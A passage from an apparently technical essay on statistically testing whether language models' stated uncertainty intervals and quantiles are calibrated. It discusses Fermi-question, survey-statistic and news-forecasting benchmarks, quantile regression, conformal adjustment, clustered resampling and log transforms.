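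Counting misses is enough to reject GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals, since there were 180 misses and only 5 would be expected. A good model would be harder to judge. If the upper bounds of its 99.8% intervals were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500 answers exceeded them, and a model with absurdly high bounds would produce the same result.

Gross overconfidence does not help the regression, because quantile regression places its line so that the intended share of outcomes lies above it, however bad the stated bounds are. At the 99.5% level, no more than two of the 500 outcomes can lie above the fitted line, and the line passes through about two. A handful of outcomes therefore determines both coefficients.

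Some of the answers in FermiEval's key may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of realFP questions because the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. Four of the flagged questions had values that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. If 5.5% of FermiEval's key were also doubtful, 27 test questions would be affected, ten times as many as should lie beyond a 99.5% bound, and the regression would be fitting mistakes in the key.

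The outer two targets, 99% and 99.8%, are best left out of the joint test because their noisy coefficients would raise the critical value and hide errors at the inner levels. That leaves four regressions and eight coefficients. An examiner would need 5,000 questions for the 99% target and 25,000 for the 99.8% target to have 25 answers beyond each bound, as at the 90% target.

### Whole-number answers

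Even at the inner levels, FermiEval violates the assumption that outcomes have a continuous density, because its answers are whole exponents. The fitted coefficients jump between a few values as the sample changes, and there is no normal distribution for the bootstrap to approximate. *Quantile Regression with Interval Data* (2017) describes a similar problem with survey answers given in brackets, where the simple estimate converges to the right bracket so quickly that it has no usable sampling distribution for inference.

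The low coverage cannot be explained by the answers being whole numbers. The correct 5% quantile of a whole-number outcome is the smallest number with at least 5% of the probability at or below it, so less than 5% lies below it. An interval with the correct whole-number bounds therefore contains at least 90% of answers, and often more.

The usual fix, from Machado and Santos Silva's *Quantiles for counts* (2005), is to smooth the counts artificially so that standard quantile-regression inference applies. The examiner adds to each outcome Y a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and runs the regression on Y + U. To recover a whole-number quantile, the examiner rounds the fitted quantile up and subtracts 1. The result depends on the random numbers, so *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Count Data* (2022) describes repeating the fit on several noisy copies of the data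 and combining the estimates.

Jittering has two known weaknesses, but they matter little here. *Bayesian density regression for count data* (2014) warns that the added noise can outweigh the signal when counts are small, but errors on Fermi questions are typically an order of magnitude or more, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude. *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019) notes that jittering may need equally spaced values. Exponents are equally spaced, unlike answers that people have rounded to 10, 20, 50 and 100. For unequally spaced values, the same paper proposes interpolating between the observed values instead of adding noise, and finds this more stable.

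What the noise does not repair is the null hypothesis. Suppose that a model correctly states 8 as the 95% quantile. Given that statement, the τ-quantile of the noisy outcome is

X + (τ − P(Y < X)) / P(Y = X).

If 90% of answers are below 8 and 8% are exactly 8, this is 8 + 0.05/0.08, or 8.63. If 94% are below and 4% are exactly 8, it is 8.25. Both models gave the best whole number available, but neither has an intercept of 0, so with enough questions the joint test would reject them for rounding as instructed. A fair test would require the fitted line to lie between X and X + 1 at every stated value X. The slope would still have to be between 0.95 and 1.05 if the stated values cover 20 orders of magnitude. But the test by Fosten and colleagues is for exact coefficient values rather than a band.

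The answer key may either round or truncate each solution's exponent. *LLMs are Overconfident* describes each label as the power of ten that best approximates the solution, so 7 × 10^6 would become 7. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat the key as dropping the leading digits, so the same quantity would become 6. Noise between 0 and 1 reasonably approximates the fraction lost by truncation, but if the key rounds, the noise should run from −0.5 to 0.5. This choice shifts the intercepts by about half an order of magnitude, so the examiner should not interpret an intercept smaller than that.

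Future tests can avoid most of this by using questions with exact answers and asking for exponents to one decimal place. Models would still tend to give round numbers, but the test can still work when forecasts are rounded.

### Conformal adjustment

*LLMs are Overconfident* corrects the intervals with the training questions. For each one, the researchers calculate how far the answer y lies outside the stated interval:

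s = max(L − y, y − U),

which is negative if the answer is inside. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Every test interval then grows by this amount, q, at both ends, from [L, U] to [L − q, U + q].

The guarantee assumes that training and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new question's score is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores, so it is no higher than q with probability at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the quality of the original intervals. On the test questions, the adjusted intervals came close to their targets. Averaged over the three commercial models, the interval score fell by 25% at the 90% target, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

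Adding a constant to every upper bound leaves its information unchanged, since anyone could subtract the constant again. The whole fall in the score is therefore a fall in miscalibration, meaning the bounds' departure from autocalibration. For GPT-4o-mini, miscalibration made up at least 7 of the original 28 points at the 90% target and more than half of the score at the 99% target. How much miscalibration remains after the adjustment is unknown.

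With 500 training questions, q is the 50th-largest score at the 90% target, the 25th-largest at 95% and the fifth-largest at 99%. At 99.8%, q is the largest score, so a single question sets the width of every interval. If the model was wrong by 20 orders of magnitude on that question, the range for the force on a tennis ball grows by 20 orders of magnitude in each direction.

In the regression, the additive adjustment changes the intercepts and leaves the slopes alone. If the true quantile is α + βX and the new bound is X′ = X + q, then

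α + βX = (α − βq) + βX′.

The upper bound's intercept falls by βq and, by the same argument, the lower bound's intercept rises by its own slope times q, while both slopes stay the same.

Intervals can reach 99% coverage and still fail autocalibration. Suppose half the questions are about everyday quantities and half about astronomical ones. The model always centres its interval on 3 for the everyday questions and 20 for the astronomical ones, and states that centre plus or minus 1. Its errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude for the everyday questions and 3 for the astronomical ones. An adjustment of q = 6 brings average coverage to 99%.

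| | Everyday | Astronomical |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted interval | −4 to 10 | 13 to 27 |
| Correct 99% interval | 0.4 to 5.6 | 12.3 to 27.7 |
| Coverage of the adjusted interval | 100% | 98% |

The everyday intervals are more than twice as wide as they should be, and the astronomical ones miss twice as often as their stated confidence implies. The regression for the upper bound has a slope of (27.7 − 5.6)/(27 − 10), or 1.30, both before and after the adjustment, while its intercept moves from 0.4 to −7.4. The slope for the lower bound is 0.70.

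*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* uses a version of the correction that scales with the stated width. It divides each training error by the width of its interval, so the correction multiplies the width instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The factor was typically between 2 and 5 on the paper's questions. Multiplying the widths changes both coefficients unless all the intervals are equally wide. In that case, it has the same effect as adding a constant.

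Scaling the intervals helps if the stated widths are in the right proportion to each other. If the model in the example had stated plus or minus 0.5 for everyday quantities and 1.5 for astronomical ones, both intervals would have been too narrow by the same factor. Multiplying the widths by 5.15 would correct them and bring the slope for the upper bound from 1.23 to 1. But if the model states those widths and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of question, the widths should not differ, and scaling increases the difference. The factor that gives 99% average coverage is then 4.65, which moves the slope further from 1, from 0.94 to 0.79.

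### Recalibration along the regression line

The other way to correct the bounds is to apply the Mincer-Zarnowitz lines fitted on the training questions. This adjusts intercept and slope together and treats each bound separately, so a model that errs mostly on one side is corrected mostly on that side, whereas additive conformal adjustment widens both sides equally. In the example with everyday and astronomical questions, the fitted lines pass through the correct bounds, and recalibration produces intervals of 0.4 to 5.6 and 12.3 to 27.7.

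The regression correction can also narrow intervals that are too wide, which a positive q cannot do. But it has no guarantee for small samples, and it requires the relation to be nearly linear. At the 99% target, 500 training questions are too few to fit the lines, for the same reason that 500 test questions are too few to test them. The conformal correction at that level depends just as much on a few answers, but it estimates one number instead of four.

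The only evidence from Fermi questions concerns best guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted their line on nine-tenths of the realFP questions and applied it to the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. This reduced the average error of single replies by a median of 2.7% across the 15 models, and by at most 11.8%. The line removed the models' tendency to guess too high, but it could not remove errors specific to a question. Because its slope was below 1, it also pulled the estimates closer together, so it did not correct the underestimation of large quantities. Such a correction would help more with intervals as narrow as GPT-4o-mini's, since much of their error is in the intercepts.

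The two corrections work well together. The formula in *LLMs are Overconfident* comes from conformalized quantile regression, a method by Romano, Patterson and Candès that fits the bounds by quantile regression and then adjusts them. For FermiEval, an examiner could fit the lines on 250 training questions, calculate q for the recalibrated bounds on the other 250, and test the result on the 500 test questions. The regression would correct the slopes, and the conformal step would restore the guarantee on average coverage. If the lines fit well, q will be small and will barely change the intercepts. At the 90% target, q would be the 25th-largest of the 250 scores, so one unusual question would not determine the width of all the other intervals.

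## Population statistics: intervals for facts that are already fixed

FermiEval's answers are whole powers of ten, and some may be wrong. Surveys supply more precise answers, because an examiner can calculate averages and percentages from the data to several digits. A health survey with thousands of participants and dozens of variables yields a huge number of these statistics, which are unlikely to have been published. Two studies have asked language models about such statistics.

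### Four hundred questions with 95% intervals

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026) used four datasets: a personality questionnaire from many countries, the American health survey NHANES, national health statistics from the NCD-RisC research network, and job and salary data from Glassdoor. The researchers wrote question templates, such as the percentage of people from a given country who are extremely high in a given trait. They listed every valid way to fill in the templates, removed those with too few responses (under 500 per group, for example), and drew 100 questions at random from each dataset.

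They gave the 400 questions to nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and tested each at up to three levels of effort. Two models without this feature served as controls. All the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek.

The 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% coverage and a median error of about 23% of the true value, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 10% coverage and a median error of about 90%.

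More reasoning did not help consistently. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but most models changed little. Across the reasoning models, higher effort widened intervals without significantly improving coverage. This pooled comparison may have missed a modest benefit because it treated the answers at each effort level as separate samples, even though the questions were the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such scores question by question, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

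The wording of the prompt may explain some of the overconfidence. The published example asks for a "95% confidence interval", which is also the usual name for a survey's margin of error. With 500 responses, that margin is at most about 4 percentage points either way, however little the model knows about the subject. A model that understood the request this way would give intervals much too narrow to reflect its own uncertainty.

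In a small experiment with 25 questions per dataset, web search made the estimates worse overall, and estimates made with search beat the unaided ones only 40% of the time. Although the facts are fixed, most of them do not appear on any web page.

### Whole distributions

*OpenEstimate*, from October 2025, has 178 questions: 74 from NHANES, 61 from PitchBook (a database of company funding) and 43 from Glassdoor. Most are about a statistic for a subgroup defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold.

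The standard prompt instructs the model to express its uncertainty by giving the parameters of a normal, lognormal or beta distribution. It also specifies that the distribution should describe uncertainty about the population figure, not variation among individuals. This avoids the ambiguity of the term "confidence interval".

To measure how informative the models' estimates were, the researchers compared them with averages from small random samples of the actual records. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the sample average.

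| Records in the sample | Glassdoor | PitchBook | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

On health questions, o4-mini's estimate was about as good as a sample of 10 to 20 people. On job questions, it was less accurate than a sample of five records. The PitchBook figures hardly depend on the sample size, perhaps because a few very large deals dominate average funding, which would make a sample of 30 companies not much more informative than a sample of five.

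Even a poor estimate can contain useful information. Combining o4-mini's distribution with a sample gave a result closer to the truth than the sample alone in 50% to 82% of cases.

They checked calibration by dividing each stated distribution into quarters, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. In all three domains, too many true values fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate. For PitchBook, too many also fell in the highest quarter, which means the distributions were too narrow. Like coverage, these shares are only averages over the questions.

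### Two levels or many

A 95% interval gives the regressions at most two quantile levels, 2.5% and 97.5%, and only if the model put equal probability in each tail. The best estimate doesn't reliably add a third, because it might be the median, mean or mode of the model's distribution. With 400 questions and calibrated intervals, only ten true values should lie beyond each bound.

The examiner can calculate the quantile at any level from a full distribution and run a regression at each level. The middle levels provide more evidence than the tails because about 45 of OpenEstimate's 178 true values should fall below the 25% quantile, but only about 9 below the 5% quantile. They can also show when a distribution has the right outer bounds but the wrong shape between them.

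Testing more than about five quantile levels adds little. Every quantile of a normal distribution is μ + zσ, where z depends only on the level, so the model gives only two numbers, μ and σ, for each question, however many quantiles the examiner computes. If it gives the same σ for every question, the gap between any two of its quantiles is also the same for every question.

The *OpenEstimate* prompt for five percentiles also asks for the type of distribution, and the two answers may conflict. They do in the prompt's own example, which gives summer temperatures a normal distribution with 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees. A normal distribution with quartiles of 24 and 28 has 5th and 95th percentiles of 21.1 and 30.9, and only 82% of its probability lies between 22 and 30, rather than 90%. A model that copied the example's even spacing would state tails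 that were too narrow for a normal distribution with its quartiles. The examiner should therefore use the stated percentiles in the regressions, not those of a fitted curve. Accuracy and calibration were about the same with this prompt as with the other.

### The source of the probability

The percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness is a fixed number. It either lies in a model's interval or it doesn't, so it seems to have no "true 95% quantile" for the model's stated quantile to match. Tomorrow's stock return is uncertain for everyone, whereas this percentage is uncertain only for those who haven't seen the data.

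An interval's stated probability can be interpreted as the model's degree of belief, which can be about anything, including a settled fact. A single settled fact can't show whether that belief was well calibrated, because a test has to compare stated probabilities with frequencies across a set of questions.

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, so the randomness comes from which questions are drawn. Let Q be a question drawn at random, Y(Q) its true answer and X(Q) the 95% quantile that the model gives for it. Y is fixed once Q is known, but before the draw X and Y have a joint distribution, which is all that the definition of autocalibration needs. For example, among all the questions in the population for which the model gives X = 30, the true 95% quantile is the number that 95% of the true answers fall below.

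The test's result therefore depends on the population of questions. Suppose a model always gives 30% as its 95% quantile for the prevalence of a health condition. The true figure exceeds 30% for 1% of questions about young adults and 25% of questions about the elderly. If five-sixths of the questions are about young adults and the rest are about the elderly, the true figure exceeds 30% for 5% of all questions, and the model is autocalibrated. If the questions are split evenly, that rate rises to 13% and the model is overconfident, even though its answers are the same.

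The same problem arises in psychological studies of people. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people's confidence in their general knowledge can suit the environment they learned in and still look excessive when experimenters choose unusually tricky questions. In their theory, a different choice of questions can make overconfidence disappear or even reverse.

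OpenEstimate also selects its questions, keeping a subgroup only if its average differs enough from the overall average. A model that is unsure how a subgroup differs will sensibly keep its estimate close to the overall average, and such estimates may be well calibrated over all subgroups. But the filter removes subgroups that are close to average, so the remaining true values tend to lie further from the overall average than the model's estimates. This would push the slope of the regression above 1.

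The two studies found errors in opposite directions on NHANES. Models overestimated OpenEstimate's health statistics, but in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* their median estimate for NHANES percentages was 18%, when the true median was 40%. The studies used different models and different questions: many of OpenEstimate's were about averages, such as cholesterol levels, and many of the other study's were about percentages. Neither result shows that models generally overestimate or underestimate health statistics.

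An examiner can at least define the population of questions exactly. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* comes close to this, because the researchers listed all the valid questions before sampling from them. The result may not apply to a later round that uses a different list.

### Sampling error in the answer key

The "true" values come from surveys, so they are also estimates. If 20% of a population has some trait, an estimate of that share from a random sample of 500 people has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. *OpenEstimate* acknowledges this limitation.

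Suppose a model's uncertainty about the population figure is normal with a standard deviation of s points, and its stated 95% interval is exactly right. The survey's sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the model's errors relative to the survey have a standard deviation of √(s² + 1.8²). If s is 10, the interval contains the survey's figure 94.6% of the time, so the sampling error hardly matters. If s is 1, coverage falls to 66%, and the examiner would wrongly call a well-informed model overconfident.

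Sampling error cannot explain coverage of 9% to 44%. For a true value of 20%, sampling error alone would produce a median error of about 6% of the value. The median error of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most accurate models, is 23%.

Random noise in the answer key can also bias a quantile regression line, although it leaves an ordinary least-squares line correct on average. Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, show that noise pulls the slopes at high and low quantiles towards the slope at the median. In their simulation, the true slope at the 90% level was 2.46, and the estimates were too low by an average of 0.22 with moderate noise and 0.35 with more. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (2026) notes that the bias can be substantial when the spread of outcomes varies with the explanatory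 variables.

The effect of noise on a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression depends on how interval widths vary. If the model is equally uncertain about every question, noise pushes the outer intercepts apart and leaves the slopes at 1. If the stated quantiles differ mainly because some intervals are wider than others, noise matters most for the narrow intervals, and the slopes fall below 1.

The examiner can reduce the problem by raising the minimum sample size. Asking for the figure that a named survey reported solves it, because the answer key is then exact and the model has to include the survey's sampling error in its own interval. This wording also works when the people who fill in a personality questionnaire may not be typical of their country.

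### Clusters of related questions

A model's errors on questions from one template tend to be related. If it misunderstands the questionnaire's cutoff for "extremely high", it will be wrong about conscientiousness in Germany, Austria and Sweden in the same way. If it has the wrong idea about Germans, it may be wrong about several of their traits.

Fosten and colleagues' bootstrap allows for dependence by copying blocks of consecutive periods, but survey questions have no time order. Sorting the questions by country produces different blocks than sorting them by trait, so the same answers could give two different critical values. If the rows are in random order, copying blocks accounts for dependence no better than copying single rows.

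The natural replacement for a block is a cluster, a group of questions likely to share errors. The examiner assigns every question to a cluster before looking at the results. If there are G clusters, the examiner forms each resample by drawing G of them at random with replacement, keeping all their questions, stated quantiles and outcomes. A cluster drawn twice counts twice. The remaining steps are the same as with blocks.

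Some evaluation software already resamples in this way when comparing models' scores, including the Python library in *evalci* (2026).

A small example shows what happens if the examiner ignores the clusters. Suppose 400 questions come from 20 templates with 20 questions each, and 32 of the true values (8%) exceed the model's stated 95% quantile, when 20 (5%) should. The number of questions per cluster is n and the correlation between misses within a cluster is ρ. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much clustering increases the variance of an average, known as the design effect:

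1 + ρ(n − 1).

With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 400 questions provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent ones.

| Treatment of the questions | Standard error of the miss rate | Excess misses in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 independent questions | 1.1 points | 2.75 | 0.006 |
| 20 clusters of 20 | 2.8 points | 1.06 | 0.29 |

Seemingly strong evidence of miscalibration could easily be due to chance. Real evaluations can show effects this large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large.

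But shared errors are not always a reason to resample clusters. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision depends on how the sample was drawn and whether it leaves out clusters in the population of interest. They simulated a population of ten million people in 100 groups, with an effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half, and sampled 1% of the people at random. The clustered standard error of the average effect was 0.100 and the unclustered one was 0.004. The unclustered one was right because the sample included people from all 100 groups.

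*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* drew its questions at random from complete lists. To draw conclusions about those lists alone, the examiner can resample single questions within each dataset, even if all the German answers are wrong in the same way. But most readers want to know about other traits, other surveys and templates not yet written. The sample contains only a few clusters from that larger population, so the examiner has to resample whole clusters.

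There may be too few clusters for the usual standard-error formulas. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that these formulas need about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against these formulas in small evaluations, including those with clustered questions.

A suitable bootstrap needs fewer clusters. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2014) describes one that keeps every cluster in each resample but gives all members of a cluster the same random weight. In simulations at the 5% level, this method rejected a true null hypothesis 9.8% of the time with 10 clusters, 6.8% with 20 and 5.4% with 100. Methods that ignored the clusters rejected it far too often. The theory assumes many small clusters, so even this bootstrap could not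 justify generalizing from four datasets to surveys in general.

Hagemann's results also raise a doubt about the unweighted joint statistic of Fosten and colleagues. Hagemann tested a clearly false hypothesis jointly at nine quantile levels, with 20 clusters and a within-cluster correlation of 0.5. An unweighted statistic rejected it only 4% of the time, while one that weighted the deviations by their estimated sampling error rejected it 79% of the time. Hagemann's statistic takes the largest deviation across the levels instead of the sum, so the figures don't apply exactly, but the unweighted sum may well have the same weakness.

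An examiner could weight the intercept and slope at each level by their two-by-two covariance matrix, estimated from the bootstrap, and sum the results across levels. This requires only two variances and one covariance per level, and it would make the result independent of the units.

The clusters may overlap. A question about conscientiousness in Germany belongs with both the German questions and the conscientiousness questions. Resampling countries does not account for errors shared across a trait. The simplest precaution is to run the test twice, resampling countries once and traits once, and reject only if both tests reject, although this does not fully account for both kinds of dependence at once.

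### Unanswered questions

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions. The researchers had limited its reasoning to 2,000 tokens, and it usually reached the limit before writing an answer. On the about 45 questions it answered, its median error was very small.

| Model | Effort | No valid answer | Median error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Low | 88.8% | 5.9% |
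| | Medium | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| | High | 0% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| | High | 0% | 20.9% |

In these figures, both models were less accurate with more reasoning, probably because the questions they answered at low effort were easier and not because the extra reasoning hurt their accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* draws the same conclusion. When a model needs few tokens to answer a question, it probably has a clear idea of the answer.

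We can infer almost nothing about the unanswered questions from the answered ones. If DeepSeek-Reasoner's intervals had contained the truth for 40% of the questions it answered at low effort, its coverage on all 400 could have been anything from 4% (if all the missing intervals would have been wrong) to 93% (if all would have been right). For Claude Opus 4.5, which left fewer than 2% of questions unanswered, the same calculation gives a range of only about 42% to 44%.

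The regressions have the same limitation. When run only on answered questions, they test whether the stated quantile equals the true one among answered questions with that stated value. This is a reasonable test for a user who sees only the model's answers, provided that the model declines the same kinds of question in use. A comparison between models or effort levels must still use only the questions answered in both conditions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner would contribute about 45 of these, so only about one true value should lie beyond each bound of a calibrated 95% interval.

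How the examiner should handle a missing answer depends on why it is missing. If the model ran out of tokens, the examiner can repeat the question with a higher limit. If it asked for clarification, the examiner can rewrite the question for every model. But a deliberate refusal may be a sensible response to ignorance, and pressing the model for a number would test behavior that users would not normally see.

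## News forecasting: intervals for quantities of very different size

News questions have answers that did not exist when the model's training ended. *QuantSightBench*, which Jeremy Qin and Maksym Andriushchenko published in April 2026, contains 1,000 such questions with numerical answers, resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The answers include the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply (117.6 million ounces) and the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash (260). They range from below 1 to above 100,000, so an examiner can't simply regress them all on the stated bounds.

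*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) introduced the pipeline behind these questions. One language model writes questions from news articles, and another rejects unsuitable ones and removes hints about the answer from the rest. Qin and Andriushchenko kept only questions with numerical answers, which the original pipeline discarded.

Some of the questions are not really forecasts, because a model may remember the answer or find it in an article. The answer to a third published example is the annual climate finance target of $300 billion, which governments agreed on in November 2024. Newspapers had reported the crash's death toll by the summer of 2025. Such questions raise coverage and pull a regression line towards the diagonal, which makes a model look better at judging its uncertainty about the future than it is.

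### Coverage by setting, effort and confidence level

The researchers tested 11 models in three settings. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received a few sentences of background. In the third, it could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before answering.

With the search tool, no model's 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. The researchers conclude that searching helps, especially for open-weight models, but two models had lower coverage with the tool. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 74.6% of outcomes with search and 76% to 78% with only the background text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's contained 68.0% with search and 70% to 73% without it.

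Reasoning effort made a clear difference for one model. These are the coverage figures for 90% intervals in the background setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, chance moves each figure by a point or two, so only the seven-point gain for Opus 4.5 is large enough to take seriously without comparing the answers question by question.

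In the same setting, the researchers asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. They plot the results without giving numbers. All three models widened their intervals when the stated confidence rose, unlike GPT-4o-mini on Fermi questions, but not by enough. Coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall grew with the level. The interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 nevertheless improved at the higher levels. A calibrated forecaster's score would get worse, because the penalty for each unit of a miss doubles from 80% to 90% and again from 90% to 95%. The 80% intervals from these two models must therefore have missed by a lot.

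Naming the confidence level in the prompt also affected coverage, which fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt left the level out. The researchers describe the intervals given without a level as less calibrated, but coverage below 90% isn't a calibration error if the interval was never stated to be a 90% interval. The models may have been giving something like one standard deviation either side of a normal forecast, which contains 68% of outcomes. A quantile regression can't test these intervals because their bounds have no level τ.

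The standard prompt is more useful because it elicits a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, enough for three regressions. However, it doesn't require the two tails to be equal. If a model's 90% intervals were calibrated and equal-tailed, about 50 of the 1,000 outcomes would lie beyond each bound, twice as many as for the FermiEval test questions.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published coverage on these questions for models released since. Chandak and Goel's group points out that a fixed set of forecasting questions loses value once models' training data extends past it, so later researchers have mostly written new questions.

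Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, generate news questions daily and score the answers the next day. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and two other models inside several search systems, and asked for seven quantiles of each number, from 5% to 95%. These quantiles, paired with the outcomes, are the data required for the joint test. But their main results are interval scores, which combine calibration with information, so we can't tell from them whether the quantiles were right.

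The most encouraging figures come from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of experiments and asked for the mean and quantiles of each result. For five of the models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. GPT-5.1's contained 65.3%. The prompt told the models to include sampling error, which may have helped.

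Vivalt also fitted straight lines to the reported effects and the mean forecasts. The slopes were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that large forecasts were slightly too large. This is close to a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, but for means rather than quantiles. The 862 questions came from only 21 papers, so the slopes may not differ reliably from 1. All the effects were in standard deviations, so no question could outweigh the rest merely because of its units.

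Good calibration on one task does not guarantee good calibration on another. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated causal effects and related quantities, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time.

### Raw units

Quantile regression is robust to extreme outcomes, but not to extreme values of the explanatory variable. The condition that determines the slope weights each question's coverage error by the question's stated value. A question with a stated value of a billion therefore counts ten million times as much as one with a stated value of 100.

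Suppose 999 questions have stated values around 100 and one has a stated value of a billion. If the outcome for the large one is 1.1 billion, the fitted line will pass almost exactly through that point, because missing it by even a small fraction would add more to the loss than all the other errors combined. The slope will be 1.1 at the 5%, 50% and 95% levels, whatever happened on the other 999 questions.

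Interval scores have the same weakness. If the outcome is one billion and a 90% interval misses it by 10%, the miss adds two billion to the total score. Chen, Liang and colleagues avoid this by comparing systems only within each question and never averaging raw scores across questions. *QuantSightBench* instead uses the logarithms of the bounds and outcomes, which also works for the regression.

### Taking logarithms

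Logarithms preserve order, so an outcome is below a stated value exactly when its logarithm is below the logarithm of that value. Questions that had the same stated value before still have the same one afterwards. Therefore

P(Y ≤ x | X = x) = P(log Y ≤ log x | log X = log x).

Taking logarithms preserves order, so a stated τ-quantile is autocalibrated on the original scale if and only if its logarithm is autocalibrated on the logarithmic scale. The null hypothesis is still an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

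Taking logarithms works for quantiles but not for means. If an outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, its mean is 505, but the mean of its base-10 logarithm is 2, which corresponds to 100. A perfect forecaster of means would fail a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression in logarithms.

If a forecaster's quantiles are wrong, the coefficients depend on whether the regression uses raw values or logarithms. If every true quantile is twice the stated one, the raw regression has intercept 0 and slope 2, while the base-10 regression has intercept 0.30 and slope 1. If every true quantile is 50 units above the stated one, the relation is a straight line in raw units and a curve in logarithms. Proportional errors seem more likely than fixed ones when the questions range from percentages to populations, so a straight line should usually fit better in logarithms. Using natural logarithms instead of base 10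 multiplies the intercept by 2.3 and its contribution to the joint statistic by 5.3, without affecting the slope.

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and both are common in the news. A storm may kill nobody, and a silver deficit may turn into a surplus. Dropping these outcomes biases the test. Suppose a model gives 1 as the 5% quantile for the number of deaths in each of 100 storms, and five of the storms kill nobody. The bound is right, but dropping the five zeros leaves no outcomes below it, so it looks too low. *QuantSightBench* doesn't explain how it treated such answers.

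A safer approach is to exclude questions using only what was known beforehand, such as by leaving out every quantity that could be zero or negative. Another option is to use a different increasing function, since any increasing function preserves autocalibration. The inverse hyperbolic sine, log(y + √(y² + 1)), is defined for every real number. It behaves like a logarithm for large values and like y near zero, although what counts as near zero depends on the choice of unit.

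Taking logarithms also means that errors are measured as ratios. Forecasting inflation of 0.1% when it is actually 0.3% becomes as bad as forecasting a cost of $1 billion when it is actually $3 billion. But forecasting that 97% of trains will run when 99% do becomes a trivial error, even though the forecast share of cancelled trains was three times the actual share. The researchers found unusually poor scores for answers between 0 and 1 and suggest that fractions require a different kind of reasoning. Part of the reason for the poor scores may be that a small absolute error is a large ratio when the answer is small.

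The scores give some idea of how far off the missed outcomes were. GPT-5.4's average log score was 7.32, and 24.7% of outcomes lay outside its intervals. The score is the interval's width plus 20 for each log unit by which the outcome falls outside it. If the intervals had no width, the average miss would be 7.32/(20 × 0.247), or 1.48 log units, which is a factor of 4.4 if the researchers used natural logarithms. The intervals do have width, so the real average must be somewhat smaller. A few answers in the wrong unit of measurement could account for much of it.

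### Pooling flatters the slope

On a logarithmic scale, no single question dominates the regression. But the quantities still vary so widely in size that the slope can be close to 1, its ideal value, even when the intervals are poor.

Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the quantities have a variance of 4, so they typically differ from the average by two orders of magnitude. The centres of the model's intervals include noise with a variance of 0.04, so they are typically off by a factor of 1.6. The formula for noisy centres gives a slope of 4/(4 + 0.04), or 0.99, which makes the model look almost perfect.

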